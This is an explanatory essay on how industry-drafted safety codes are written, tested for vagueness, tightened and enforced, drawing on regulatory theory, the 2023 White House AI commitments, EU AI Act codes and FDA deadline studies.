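# Industry-drafted safety codes: how deadlines and drafters shape them, and how they are tightened and enforced

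## What an industry-drafted safety code is and who does what

An industry-drafted safety code is a set of commitments on preventing harm that the companies in a sector, or their trade association, write for themselves. Governments often ask for one. A minister or regulator names a problem, such as false information on social media or severe risks from AI models, sets a deadline, and warns that binding rules will follow if the code is missing or inadequate. The prospect of binding rules is called the legislative threat. Companies that formally agree to follow the code are its signatories.

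When a government gives an industry a deadline to write its own safety commitments, are the results vague, and what happens to them? A commitment is vague if an outsider cannot tell from its wording whether the company has kept it. Two obvious possible causes are the short deadline and the fact that the companies write the commitments themselves. Officials need to know which is responsible, because more time would fix vagueness caused by the deadline but would do little if the cause is who writes the commitments.

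### From voluntary promises to statute

In self-regulation, an industry writes, monitors and enforces its own rules, and the state has no legal role. In co-regulation, an industry writes or helps write rules within a legal framework that lets a public authority approve, reject or enforce them. In direct regulation, the legislature or a regulator writes, monitors and enforces the rules. In *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, treats these forms as parts of a continuous scale, partly because the state rarely stays out altogether. Ofcom found that industries had set up most self-regulatory schemes at least partly because they expected legislation if they did not.

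In *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015), the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) adds a level called quasi-regulation, where officials press companies to comply with rules, or help write them, but have no formal power to enforce them. Another level, enforced self-regulation, comes from the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite.

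| Form | Who writes the rules | Who can enforce them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry | The industry | British mobile operators' 2004 code on young people's access to unsuitable content |
| Quasi-regulation | The industry, often with officials' help | The industry, under government pressure | Agreements between an industry and a government |
| Co-regulation | Usually a trade association | The industry first, then a regulator | Australian broadcasting codes |
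| Enforced self-regulation | Each company for itself | The company's own inspectors, then a regulator and the courts | Roof-support plans in US coal mines (in part) |
| Direct regulation | The legislature or a regulator | A regulator and the courts | Licence conditions |

Whether a document is called a "code" therefore has little bearing on how it is enforced. As ACMA points out, codes can exist at most points on the scale, and the main difference between those points is how companies are held to the code. Two codes could have identical wording, yet breaching one might lead to bad publicity and breaching the other to a fine. Co-regulation alone takes several forms. A law may make a code binding only on the companies that subscribe to it, include a reserve power to make the code compulsory, or require the industry to have a code and impose a government standard if none appears.

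*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) first set out the procedure named in the fourth row. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax, and citizens' groups comment at this stage. The company then sets up its own inspection group, whose director is criminally liable for failing to tell the agency whenever management overrules the group. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. Co-regulation differs mainly in that the state deals with an association and the whole sector shares one set of rules.

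In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite found no complete scheme of this kind, but they found parts of one in use. American coal mine operators could write their own roof support plans, which the mine safety agency then approved. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a company official to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no other case in which an executive went to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had ratified.

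Their larger argument is about how a regulator should move along the scale. They picture a pyramid with self-regulation at the base, then enforced self-regulation, then government rules with discretionary punishment, and government rules with automatic punishment at the top. A regulator starts at the base and climbs only if the industry abuses its freedom. Because the industry knows the regulator can climb, it has a reason to make the lower levels work. If this is right, a government that rules out legislation should expect worse voluntary codes.

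### How a code is made, and what each party wants from it

A code starts when a regulator asks an industry to write one. The regulator wants a quicker and cheaper remedy than a statute, and it wants to keep its reserve powers. Sometimes the law requires it to ask. Under Australian telecommunications law, ACMA must give the industry a chance to solve a problem before it considers other intervention. Trade associations generally welcome this. Some of the industry bodies that answered Ofcom's consultation wanted self-regulation to be the default, while a British viewers' and listeners' group wanted the regulator to keep backstop powers in all but the most exceptional cases. But BT, the telephone company, remarked that statutory rules can be more predictable and so more attractive to the firms that must follow them.

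The association's staff or a committee of its members usually drafts the code. The association needs a text its members will accept, while each company wants wording that fits its existing systems and imposes the same costs on its competitors. Civil society groups want a seat on the committee, and some evidence suggests that a seat matters more than the public consultation that follows. Lee and Wilding (2021), in *Towards Responsiveness*, examined seven Australian industry bodies that had drafted communications codes and concluded that their engagement with consumers and citizens often fell short. They also report Lee's earlier study of three telecommunications codes, in which consumer representatives on the working committees contributed significantly to the codes' legitimacy, while written submissions from the public counted for almost nothing. Even so, a seat does not guarantee that consumers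 will be well protected. The Australian consumer organisation CHOICE had helped develop codes in telecommunications and other industries, but was so frustrated with the protection consumers got that it commissioned Galexia (2008) to document the problems.

Under co-regulation, a regulator then reviews the finished draft. The regulator wants a text that it can defend in public and, if necessary, enforce. Australian regulators must also be satisfied that the public had a chance to comment. Companies want a prompt decision and few changes. Yahoo! and an industry group on broadband told Ofcom that co-regulation works only if the regulator limits itself to approving codes and intervening as a last resort. Civil society has the most leverage during this review, provided that the regulator is prepared to reject the draft.

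The next step is signature or registration. Registration is a regulator's formal acceptance of an industry draft, which makes the code enforceable and can apply it to a whole section of an industry. A voluntary code binds only its signatories, so a company can gain by staying outside and letting its competitors bear the cost. Regulators therefore care about coverage. When an advertising trade body argued that a scheme need not have wide participation at the start, Ofcom answered that it would need to be sure wide participation would develop within an acceptable time.

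When a code is monitored, the regulator and outside groups want records, while companies want to keep their internal reports private. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this conflict after 1978, when it began requiring drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality assurance units. The industry argued that these units would stop writing frank reports if the FDA could read them and the public could get them through freedom-of-information requests. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, the agency accepted the argument and agreed not to ask for the units' findings in routine inspections, though it still audited whether the units worked.

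Revising a code can tighten or loosen it. Consumer groups usually hope for tighter rules, and companies want rules that keep up with their products and cost less to follow. In 2015, under a government deregulation programme, ACMA was looking for matters to move from telecommunications codes into guidelines that the industry alone would administer.

The trade association's interests shift at the last stage, enforcement. One company's flagrant breach can lead to legislation that binds the whole industry, so an association may be willing to discipline a member it would otherwise defend. The regulator needs sanctions of varying severity. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that an agency whose only real power is to withdraw a licence can rarely use it, and companies know this.

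### Arguments for industry drafting

Companies know things about their own operations that officials do not. Braithwaite interviewed more than 200 senior executives at some fifty transnational companies and found that their internal rules covered a much wider range of hazards than government regulations did. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year and gave notice. The comparison shows that companies can find out more than the state can, but not that they would put what they know into a public code. Braithwaite calls this gap between ability and willingness the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation.

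Enforced self-regulation also makes rules quicker to write and easier to revise. If researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, a government rule may take years because every affected industry will object to it. Under enforced self-regulation, each company would have to write stricter rules at once, and the willing ones would already be following theirs while the agency argued with the rest. An agency could also let one company try a new control method without setting a precedent for the others. These are good arguments, but they assume that each company writes its own rules. Ayres and Braithwaite say that consensus comes faster within one firm than across an industry. An association drafting for fifty members has to negotiate much as a government does, so a sector-wide code provides only part of the benefit.

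Companies may also be more committed to rules they write themselves. Braithwaite cites a review of organisational research which found that people tend to accept decisions they helped make and to carry them out better. By contrast, a drug company executive told him that if the firm fudged a research result, it was the health department's job to find out. A company that had written the rule would find that excuse harder to use. Its commitment should be weaker if a regulator rejected its first draft and insisted on something stricter, so commitment would be weakest where the public most needs a strict rule.

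### Arguments against it

The most obvious objection is conflict of interest, since stricter rules cost the companies drafting them more. Ayres and Braithwaite, who favour company-written rules in some settings, concede that many companies would slip provisions past the regulator and that company lawyers would check the text more closely than any government employee. They admit they have no satisfactory answer, except that companies also find loopholes in government-written rules. They suspect that simple rules for one company would be no easier to evade than complex rules for everyone, but leave the question to future evidence.

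A sector-wide code can also be weakened by the need for agreement. If an association needs all its members to agree, the least willing member can hold out until the code requires little more than that member already does. This fits ACMA's expectation that industry schemes work better where there are few companies, with similar interests and wide coverage of the market. Reset.Tech's *How outdated approaches to regulation harm children and young people* found that a proposed industry-drafted code in Australia would still have let companies collect children's precise location, while regulator-drafted codes elsewhere prevented unnecessary collection. This suggests that the choice of drafter matters, but Reset.Tech is a campaign group that opposes industry drafting, and the countries differ in other ways too.

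Critics also fear that a code postpones legislation. Companies gain from delay even when they expect to comply eventually. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a rational firm delays complying wherever enforcement is negotiated, because waiting defers its costs and may win concessions. A request for a code opens such a negotiation. The remedy in the pyramid is to penalize delay by escalating, which requires a government willing to do so. Brookes reports in *‘We have been overtaken’* that an official review of Australia's Online Safety Act eventually judged the industry-led arrangements "not good enough" and called for a statutory duty of care instead.

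The weight of these objections depends on the danger. Australian government guidance, quoted in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form*, favours direct regulation for high-risk problems and self-regulation where the risk is low and there is no major health or safety concern. ACMA gives similar advice about serious risks, but also thinks self-regulation can suit fast-changing industries, where fixed rules go out of date. Codes on online harm and AI models deal with both serious risks and fast-changing industries, which is a large part of why people disagree about them.

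### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Tight deadlines and industry drafting usually come from the same decision. A government that wants results without a statute asks the industry to write a code and sets a deadline to give the request some force. If the code turns out vague, either the short deadline or the industry's role in drafting could explain it. Comparing the code with a statute that officials spent five years preparing does not show which, because the statute had both more time and different drafters.

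A third possible cause of vagueness is the variety of businesses a code covers, which can make it vague whoever writes it and however long they take. Most countries, for example, require companies to report "true and fair" accounts or to follow accepted accounting standards, and Braithwaite complains that such phrases are so loose that a company on trial can always find an expert to defend its books. Legislators wrote those laws, not an industry association working to a deadline, and they chose loose words because no single detailed standard would suit banks, manufacturers and backyard businesses alike.

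The informative cases are therefore those with either a deadline or industry drafters, but not both. Comparisons between them are imperfect because the sector, the law and the strength of the legislative threat also vary. The EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation had both, since online platforms and advertisers wrote it in 2018 to the European Commission's timetable. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, which are models usable for many tasks, to a deadline in the AI Act. British advertising is nearly the reverse, with an industry committee that has kept and revised its own code for decades. Australian industry bodies drafted eight online safety codes under a statute, and the eSafety Commissioner (2023) refused to register two of them. Banking codes began as voluntary promises by banks, and in some countries legislators or regulators later replaced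 or backed them with binding rules. AI developers' safety frameworks, in which each company says how it will assess and handle severe risks from its models, are closer to the firm-by-firm rules that Braithwaite proposed, though companies first wrote them when no agency could send them back for revision.

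## Testing whether a commitment is vague

Comparing codes requires a test of vagueness that gives roughly the same answer whoever applies it. Otherwise an industry's critics will call its code vague, the industry will call it flexible, and nobody can settle the matter. Five questions about the wording do most of the work:

1. Who acts? The answer should be a company or, better, a particular team or officer within it.
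2. What do they do? It should be an action that someone outside the company would recognise, such as publishing a report.
3. To what threshold? This means how much, how often or how well.
4. By when? The answer can be a date, or an event such as the release of a product.
5. What evidence shows it? An outsider must be able to obtain it.

A promise can be quite clear and still give outsiders no way to check whether it was kept. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of voluntary commitments, AI companies promised to limit access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to staff whose jobs require it. A company's own security team could check this, but outsiders could not because the companies never promised to publish anything about it.

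### Precision, obligation and delegation

The five tests mainly measure precision, which is only one of the things that make a rule effective. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes agreements between states along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously its wording defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have authorised someone else, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply it.

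Each dimension can vary independently. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. The Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute, is binding but imprecise, because it prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and relies on courts to decide which agreements qualify. A code could therefore pass all five tests and still be unenforceable, and a binding law could fail several of them and still work.

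Abbott and colleagues also give a scale of precision. Commitments at the top leave only narrow questions of interpretation. Standards such as "do not drive recklessly" are near the bottom and have meaning only in relation to particular situations. Commitments at the very bottom are so vague that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. A standard becomes much easier to check once a court has applied it in enough cases, so whether it is vague in practice depends on delegation.

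They found that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to assess compliance, and they argue that negotiators usually choose such wording deliberately. Similarly, according to the US State Department's manual, undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intention not to be legally bound. If industry codes are also vague by choice, more time would do little to make them precise. But this argument concerns governments, and companies facing the threat of legislation may behave differently.

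### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the companies kept their commitments.

The researchers first had to make the commitments checkable, because the text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a verbatim excerpt, and wrote criteria for each one. Scoring 16 companies took 480 judgements. For evidence, they used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the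 whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The averages for each commitment, taken from the paper's table, varied even more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
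| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its dangerous behaviours) | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Some of these figures need caveats. Companies that made no audio or image models received a full score for marking AI-generated content, although the seven companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. The score for protecting model weights is 23% in the table but 17% in the abstract because they treat Palantir differently. The researchers believed Palantir was not a frontier developer, so the table gives it a full score by default, while the abstract's figure counts it as zero. Small gaps between companies mean little, because some companies' scores also differ between the text and the tables. Microsoft, for example,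 has 83% in one and 73% in the other.

The two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but with two possible answers and scores split almost evenly, two people guessing would agree about half the time. The researchers name the ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail the companies published. Two people using the same rubric disagreed about a quarter of the time, so a company and its critics would presumably disagree more often.

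The method's main limit is that it scores only what companies disclose. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish information, and some companies had good security reasons for keeping quiet. The researchers also gave credit for a positive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

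The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against about 43% for those who joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. An earlier investigation by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*, based on companies' answers to her questions, similarly found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

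Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, stating the goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Commitments should also be targeted, so that a company that builds no models does not promise to guard model weights, and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did for each one. These recommendations cover most of the five tests, but include a date only for the report. The researchers found that the White House had adopted some of this advice in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Meta and Microsoft, for example, had different obligations because they run different platforms.

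A reporting requirement does not guarantee useful evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes companies' reports on how they follow the G7's voluntary AI code. In response to a question about how the company classifies risks, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to a section of Anthropic's website. That section provides the information, but it is still the company's own account.

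### What became of the commitments

The companies did not formally withdraw the commitments, and no later government has cancelled them, but the rules around them have weakened. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a January 2025 executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. The companies can revise their commitments unilaterally, and there is no forum where they must justify their safety decisions.

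Anthropic's record shows how little the White House commitments require of a signatory. Wang and colleagues praised the company for a web page that matched its practices to its promises. In November 2024 that page listed the White House commitments as the fourth of eight sets. By early March 2025 Anthropic had deleted them from the page, as the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports the deletion and a statement by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. The deletion broke no commitment, because the signatories had never promised to keep a public list.

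It is also unclear when the commitments end. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. California has since passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, and Anthropic now keeps one framework to comply with that law and a separate voluntary policy that can go beyond it. The White House text does not specify who decides whether a state law that covers some of the same risks ends the corresponding federal promises.

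### Rewriting one commitment

The seventh commitment includes the sentence "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". These teams handle abuse and harmful uses of a company's products. The sentence commits companies but doesn't name an officer or team within them responsible for carrying it out. "Empowering" could mean more money, more staff or the authority to stop a product launch. "Generally" removes any threshold, and the sentence sets no date and requires no evidence of compliance.

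To score the commitment, Wang and colleagues had to define it. A company passed if it identified a trust and safety team and its documents showed that the team had enough resources and authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made trust and safety assessments part of their process before launching a model, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Amazon had trained employees on fairness and privacy, which was not enough. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee but failed because its documents did not mention a trust and safety team, so the score may partly reflect what a company calls its teams. This criterion is much clearer than the original wording, but "enough resources" is still a matter of opinion.

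A version that an outsider could check might read:

> Within six months of signing, each signatory that releases AI models to the public will publish the name of the executive who leads its trust and safety team. Before the company publicly releases a new model, that executive will approve or reject the release in writing. The company will release a rejected model only if its chief executive overrules the decision in writing. Within 30 days of each release, the company will publish the executive's decision, its date and any decision overruling it. Each year an outside auditor will compare these publications with the company's internal records and publish the findings.

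| Test | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | "Companies" | The head of trust and safety, the chief executive and an auditor |
| What do they do? | "Empowering" | Approve or reject each release, and publish the decision |
| To what threshold? | None | Every new model; no release after a rejection unless the chief executive overrules it |
| By when? | None | Six months for the name, before release for the decision, 30 days for publication |
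| What evidence shows it? | None | Published decisions and a yearly audit |

An executive who approves everything would still satisfy the rewritten version. A company could also avoid it by describing a major new model as an update to an old one, so "new model" needs a definition. Most importantly, the drafter had to choose a meaning for "empowering" and chose authority over releases instead of staff or money, which some signatories would have refused to accept. The original wording may have survived because it let everyone sign without agreeing on what "empowering" meant.

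### Vague commitments and weak ones

A commitment can be precise and still weak, although critics often treat vagueness and weakness as one problem. The rewritten version above is both more precise and more demanding than the original. It could instead have read, "By 1 January, each signatory will publish the name of its head of trust and safety." Anyone could check that, but it would give the team no power.

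In the White House text, for example, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. All 16 met this commitment because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government standards agency had set up. An outsider can check this from the membership list, but a company can join and contribute nothing. When the researchers asked whether a company's forum actually shared sensitive information about risks, only seven passed.

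Commitments can also be weak because of limits on which models they cover. In the July 2023 text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any already released. A company that always released the second most powerful model would have had no duty under the text to red-team or report on it. The September version compares each new model with the company's own most advanced one, which closes most of that gap. Neither version explains how to measure overall power, so the limit is also vague.

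Conversely, a vague rule can be demanding. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a sign reading "drive slowly" might slow them to 40 if they take it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. This depends on the drivers' good faith, and Abbott and colleagues add that general wording usually lets people interpret a rule in their own interest.

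Vague commitments and weak ones need different remedies. A regulator can often fix a vague commitment by asking the drafters what they meant and writing the answer down. Fixing a weak one requires enough bargaining power to make companies do something they would rather not do. Tightening the wording of a weak commitment can make matters worse, because the code will then look rigorous even though every signatory will pass.

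Companies can break precise promises too, but outsiders can tell when they do. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that xAI promised in its own framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers usually publish them. By contrast, anyone counting the companies that had failed to empower their trust and safety teams would first have to decide what that phrase meant.

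### When open wording is better

The argument for open wording is that principles outlast technical change, while detailed rules go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy the letter and ignore the purpose. The White House commitments give some support to both points. The July 2023 text named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of the industry frontier. Later models soon surpassed all three, but the general phrase "current industry frontier" still has a meaning. The forum commitment shows how a company can satisfy the wording and do nothing more. Precise rules also contain precise exceptions, which lawyers can use.

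There is also a political argument for loose wording. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states, firms and activists often prefer less precise or less binding arrangements, and that these have significant advantages. An open text may be the only one that all the parties will sign, and they can tighten it later. The Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer (1985) was binding but mostly general, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and detailed rules. This is a good precedent for starting with loose wording, provided that somebody returns to tighten it.

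Lawyers describe the choice as one between rules and standards. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, the legislature decides in advance what is unacceptable, while a standard, such as a ban on reckless driving, leaves a court to decide afterwards on the facts of each case. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community used both in its competition law. It banned price-fixing agreements outright, because its drafters could foresee them, and added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, to catch those they could not foresee. The European courts and the Community's institutions then developed the general ban into a detailed body of law.

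Open wording works there because someone other than the companies decides what it means. Abbott and colleagues observe that where courts and agencies are weak, the parties an imprecise rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. This applies to the White House commitments. Meta, for instance, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public, but neither side had the authority to settle the question.

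An outside interpreter is necessary but may not be enough, as Braithwaite's complaint about "true and fair" accounts suggests. The interpreter also needs access to the company's records and enough cases to settle what the words mean, and it should publish its decisions so that other companies know what the words require. A co-regulatory code with an active regulator could meet these conditions, but a purely voluntary code usually cannot, so its wording has to be more precise.

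Even when these conditions hold, the argument for open wording applies to only part of a commitment. New technology can make a required action or threshold obsolete, but it rarely changes who is responsible, when they must report or what records they must publish. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the main text general enough for the public to follow and putting the details in an appendix. A red-teaming commitment, for example, could let the company choose its methods but require it to publish, on the day of release, who tested the model, how long they had and what they found.

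## Setting the deadline and the threat of legislation

If a government gives the drafters of a code too little time, they may be unable to agree on definite wording. But without a deadline, or a consequence for missing it, the companies may have no reason to agree to anything costly.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

"The deadline" for a code backed by law can mean any of three dates. The completion date is when the drafters must finish the text. The application date is when the legal duty behind the code begins to bind companies. The enforcement date is when an authority can begin to penalise them. A purely voluntary code has only a completion date.

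| Code | Text finished | Duty applies | Authority can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House AI commitments | July 2023 | No legal duty | No authority |
| EU code for general-purpose AI models | July 2025, about ten weeks late | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| EU code on marking AI-generated content | June 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 |

For a year, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the European Commission's AI Office could not yet enforce. A company deciding how much to spend on compliance will probably care most about the enforcement date. The enforcement dates come from the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).

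If the drafters finish after the duty applies, companies have to comply without the guidance the code was meant to give. If they finish only just before, companies have little time to change their products, and the regulator loses its main source of leverage, because rejecting the draft would leave no code in place when the duty begins. A regulator that wants to be able to reject a draft therefore needs a completion date several months before the duty applies.

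### How a tight date can produce vague text

Suppose ten AI companies are drafting a commitment on outside testing. One proposes giving testers 30 days with each new model, and another will accept no more than five. If the code needs everyone's agreement, either company can block it. With six months left before the deadline, the drafters could commission a study of how long testing takes, or one company could give way on testing in return for a concession on reporting. With three days left, they are likely to write "adequate time", which both companies can sign without changing their positions.

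A short timetable also limits what outsiders can contribute. Companies already know their systems and have staff to follow the drafting, while a consumer group may need weeks to work out what a technical clause would permit. If the drafters publish the text a fortnight before the deadline, they will have little time to act on comments.

The regulator then receives a vague text and has to decide whether to accept it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar dilemma for public agencies. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the punishment can be quick, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and take years to appear. A minister who has announced a date for a code is in much the same position, since a late code makes news immediately but a vague one may not cause trouble until somebody tries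 to enforce it.

More time would help if the drafters lack information, such as how long a good test takes, but much less if they have the information and disagree about who should pay.

### What a credible threat can extract

Ofcom found that industries had set up most self-regulatory schemes partly because they expected legislation, which suggests that threats can produce commitments. The economists Segerson and Miceli model how large a commitment a threat can produce in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a working paper that preceded a 1998 journal article. They write about pollution, but the reasoning applies to any costly commitment. The regulator can negotiate with a single firm or, as Segerson and Wu (2006) note, an industry representative.

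In the model, a regulator and a firm negotiate a code for the firm to follow. If they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. The firm compares the cost of the code with the expected cost of refusing it, which is the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that it passes. If the law would cost the firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, refusing costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so the firm should accept a code that costs it up to about 30 and refuse one that costs more. A firm that dislikes uncertainty might pay slightly more than 30 to avoid the risk.

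The regulator makes a similar comparison. Voluntary agreements can be cheaper than laws because firms can choose their own methods. Suppose a firm can provide the same protection under a code for 20% less than under the law. If the regulator refuses the code and hopes for the law, it can expect, on average, as much protection as 30 spent under the law would bring. A code that costs the firm 24 would provide the same protection, so the regulator should not accept one that costs less. Both sides gain from any code that costs between 24 and 30.

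| Chance of the law without a code | Least the regulator should accept | Most the firm should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 24 | 30 |
| 60% | 48 | 60 |
| 90% | 72 | 90 |

Bargaining power determines where in the range the two sides settle. At a 30% chance of the law, a firm that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will get a code costing 24, and a regulator that can do so will get one costing 30. Doubling the chance to 60% moves the range to between 48 and 60, so a weak regulator with a 60% threat does better than a strong one with a 30% threat. This depends partly on the 20% saving, since a larger saving would widen the range and make bargaining power more important. Segerson and Miceli's own model is more general. They show that, with a single firm, an agreement benefiting both sides always exists, and a more probable law generally leads the firm to do more. If the probability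 is high enough, the firm may, but won't necessarily, do as much as is best for society.

Delay can weaken the threat, and so can the chance that the government will legislate anyway. If the law would not bind the firm for three years, and the firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, a cost of 100 is worth only about 75 today. The most the firm should spend on the code then falls from 30 to about 23, though the least the regulator should accept also falls if it is equally impatient. Without the delay, if a 10% chance of the law remains after the firm signs, and the firm would have to pay for both, it should spend no more than 20 on the code. Regulators like to keep their reserve powers, but the more likely they seem to use them against companies that have signed, the less companies gain by signing.

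The probability of legislation also changes with politics. *A Race for the Regs* uses data on US laws and rules from 1995 to 2014 to show that Congress is more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finish rules faster in those periods, and deadlines speed them up further. An industry that expects a divided government after the next election has a reason to drag out negotiations, because the chance of a law may fall from 30% to 10% while it waits.

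When an industry has many firms, each may hope that the others will sign the code so that it can avoid legislation without signing. Suppose that each of ten companies would pay 25 under the code, and that one company's refusal would raise the chance of a law costing each company 100 from zero to 5%. Refusing costs that company 5 on average and saves it 25. If all ten reason this way, there is no code. Segerson and Miceli find that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely. One remedy is a code that takes effect only when an agreed share of the market has signed, which makes each refusal more likely to lead to a law. Another is registration, which can bind the whole sector.

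The model also assumes that both sides know what the company has agreed to do. If the commitment is vague, a company can sign a code that seems to cost 30 but spend only 10 on it. The government then gives up a 30% chance of legislation for a third of the protection it expected. A stronger threat may make this worse, because a company facing an expensive law has more reason to sign a code, and a vague code is the cheapest to comply with. A threat is therefore more useful to a government that can check the draft's wording before withdrawing the threat.

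### Drug reviews: the most detailed evidence on deadlines and quality

Drug reviews at the FDA, the US agency that decides whether companies may sell new drugs, are an unusually good test of whether deadlines harm quality. The agency had no time limit for reviewing a drug until 1992, when Congress let it collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. It risked losing the money if it was too slow. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, shortened to 10 months after 1997.

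In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. About 14% of them were withdrawn from the market or given a new "black-box" warning, the most severe kind of label warning, compared with 3% of the other drugs.

The FDA objected that Carpenter's data contained mistakes. KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* that Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the agency's own records also had errors. He released his data and revised the figures to 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The gap remained large, but it is based on only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few corrections could change it noticeably.

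Carpenter and colleagues revisited the question in a 2012 paper with more data and more controls. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a not-yet-approved drug in each month of review. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, the approval rate in month six was about eight times the rate in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before there were deadlines, approvals did not peak in month six. For other drugs, the peak came in month 12 while the limit was 12 months and in month 10 after the limit changed. This pattern is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

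They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times those for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. They controlled for the disease treated, priority status, the number of existing drugs for that disease, and the company's experience. Data from the FDA's advisory committees led Carpenter and colleagues to suspect that the agency was cutting short the last stage of a review, when reviewers settle the label and decide how to communicate the risks.

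Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the finding on safety in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 paper omits obvious confounding variables and contains several clear errors. When they reran the analysis with cleaned data and other controls, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also criticised the 2008 study, so the agency had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter had already conceded some errors. Reviewers may also take longest over the drugs that worry them most, in which case drugs approved near the deadline would have more safety problems even if nobody rushed.

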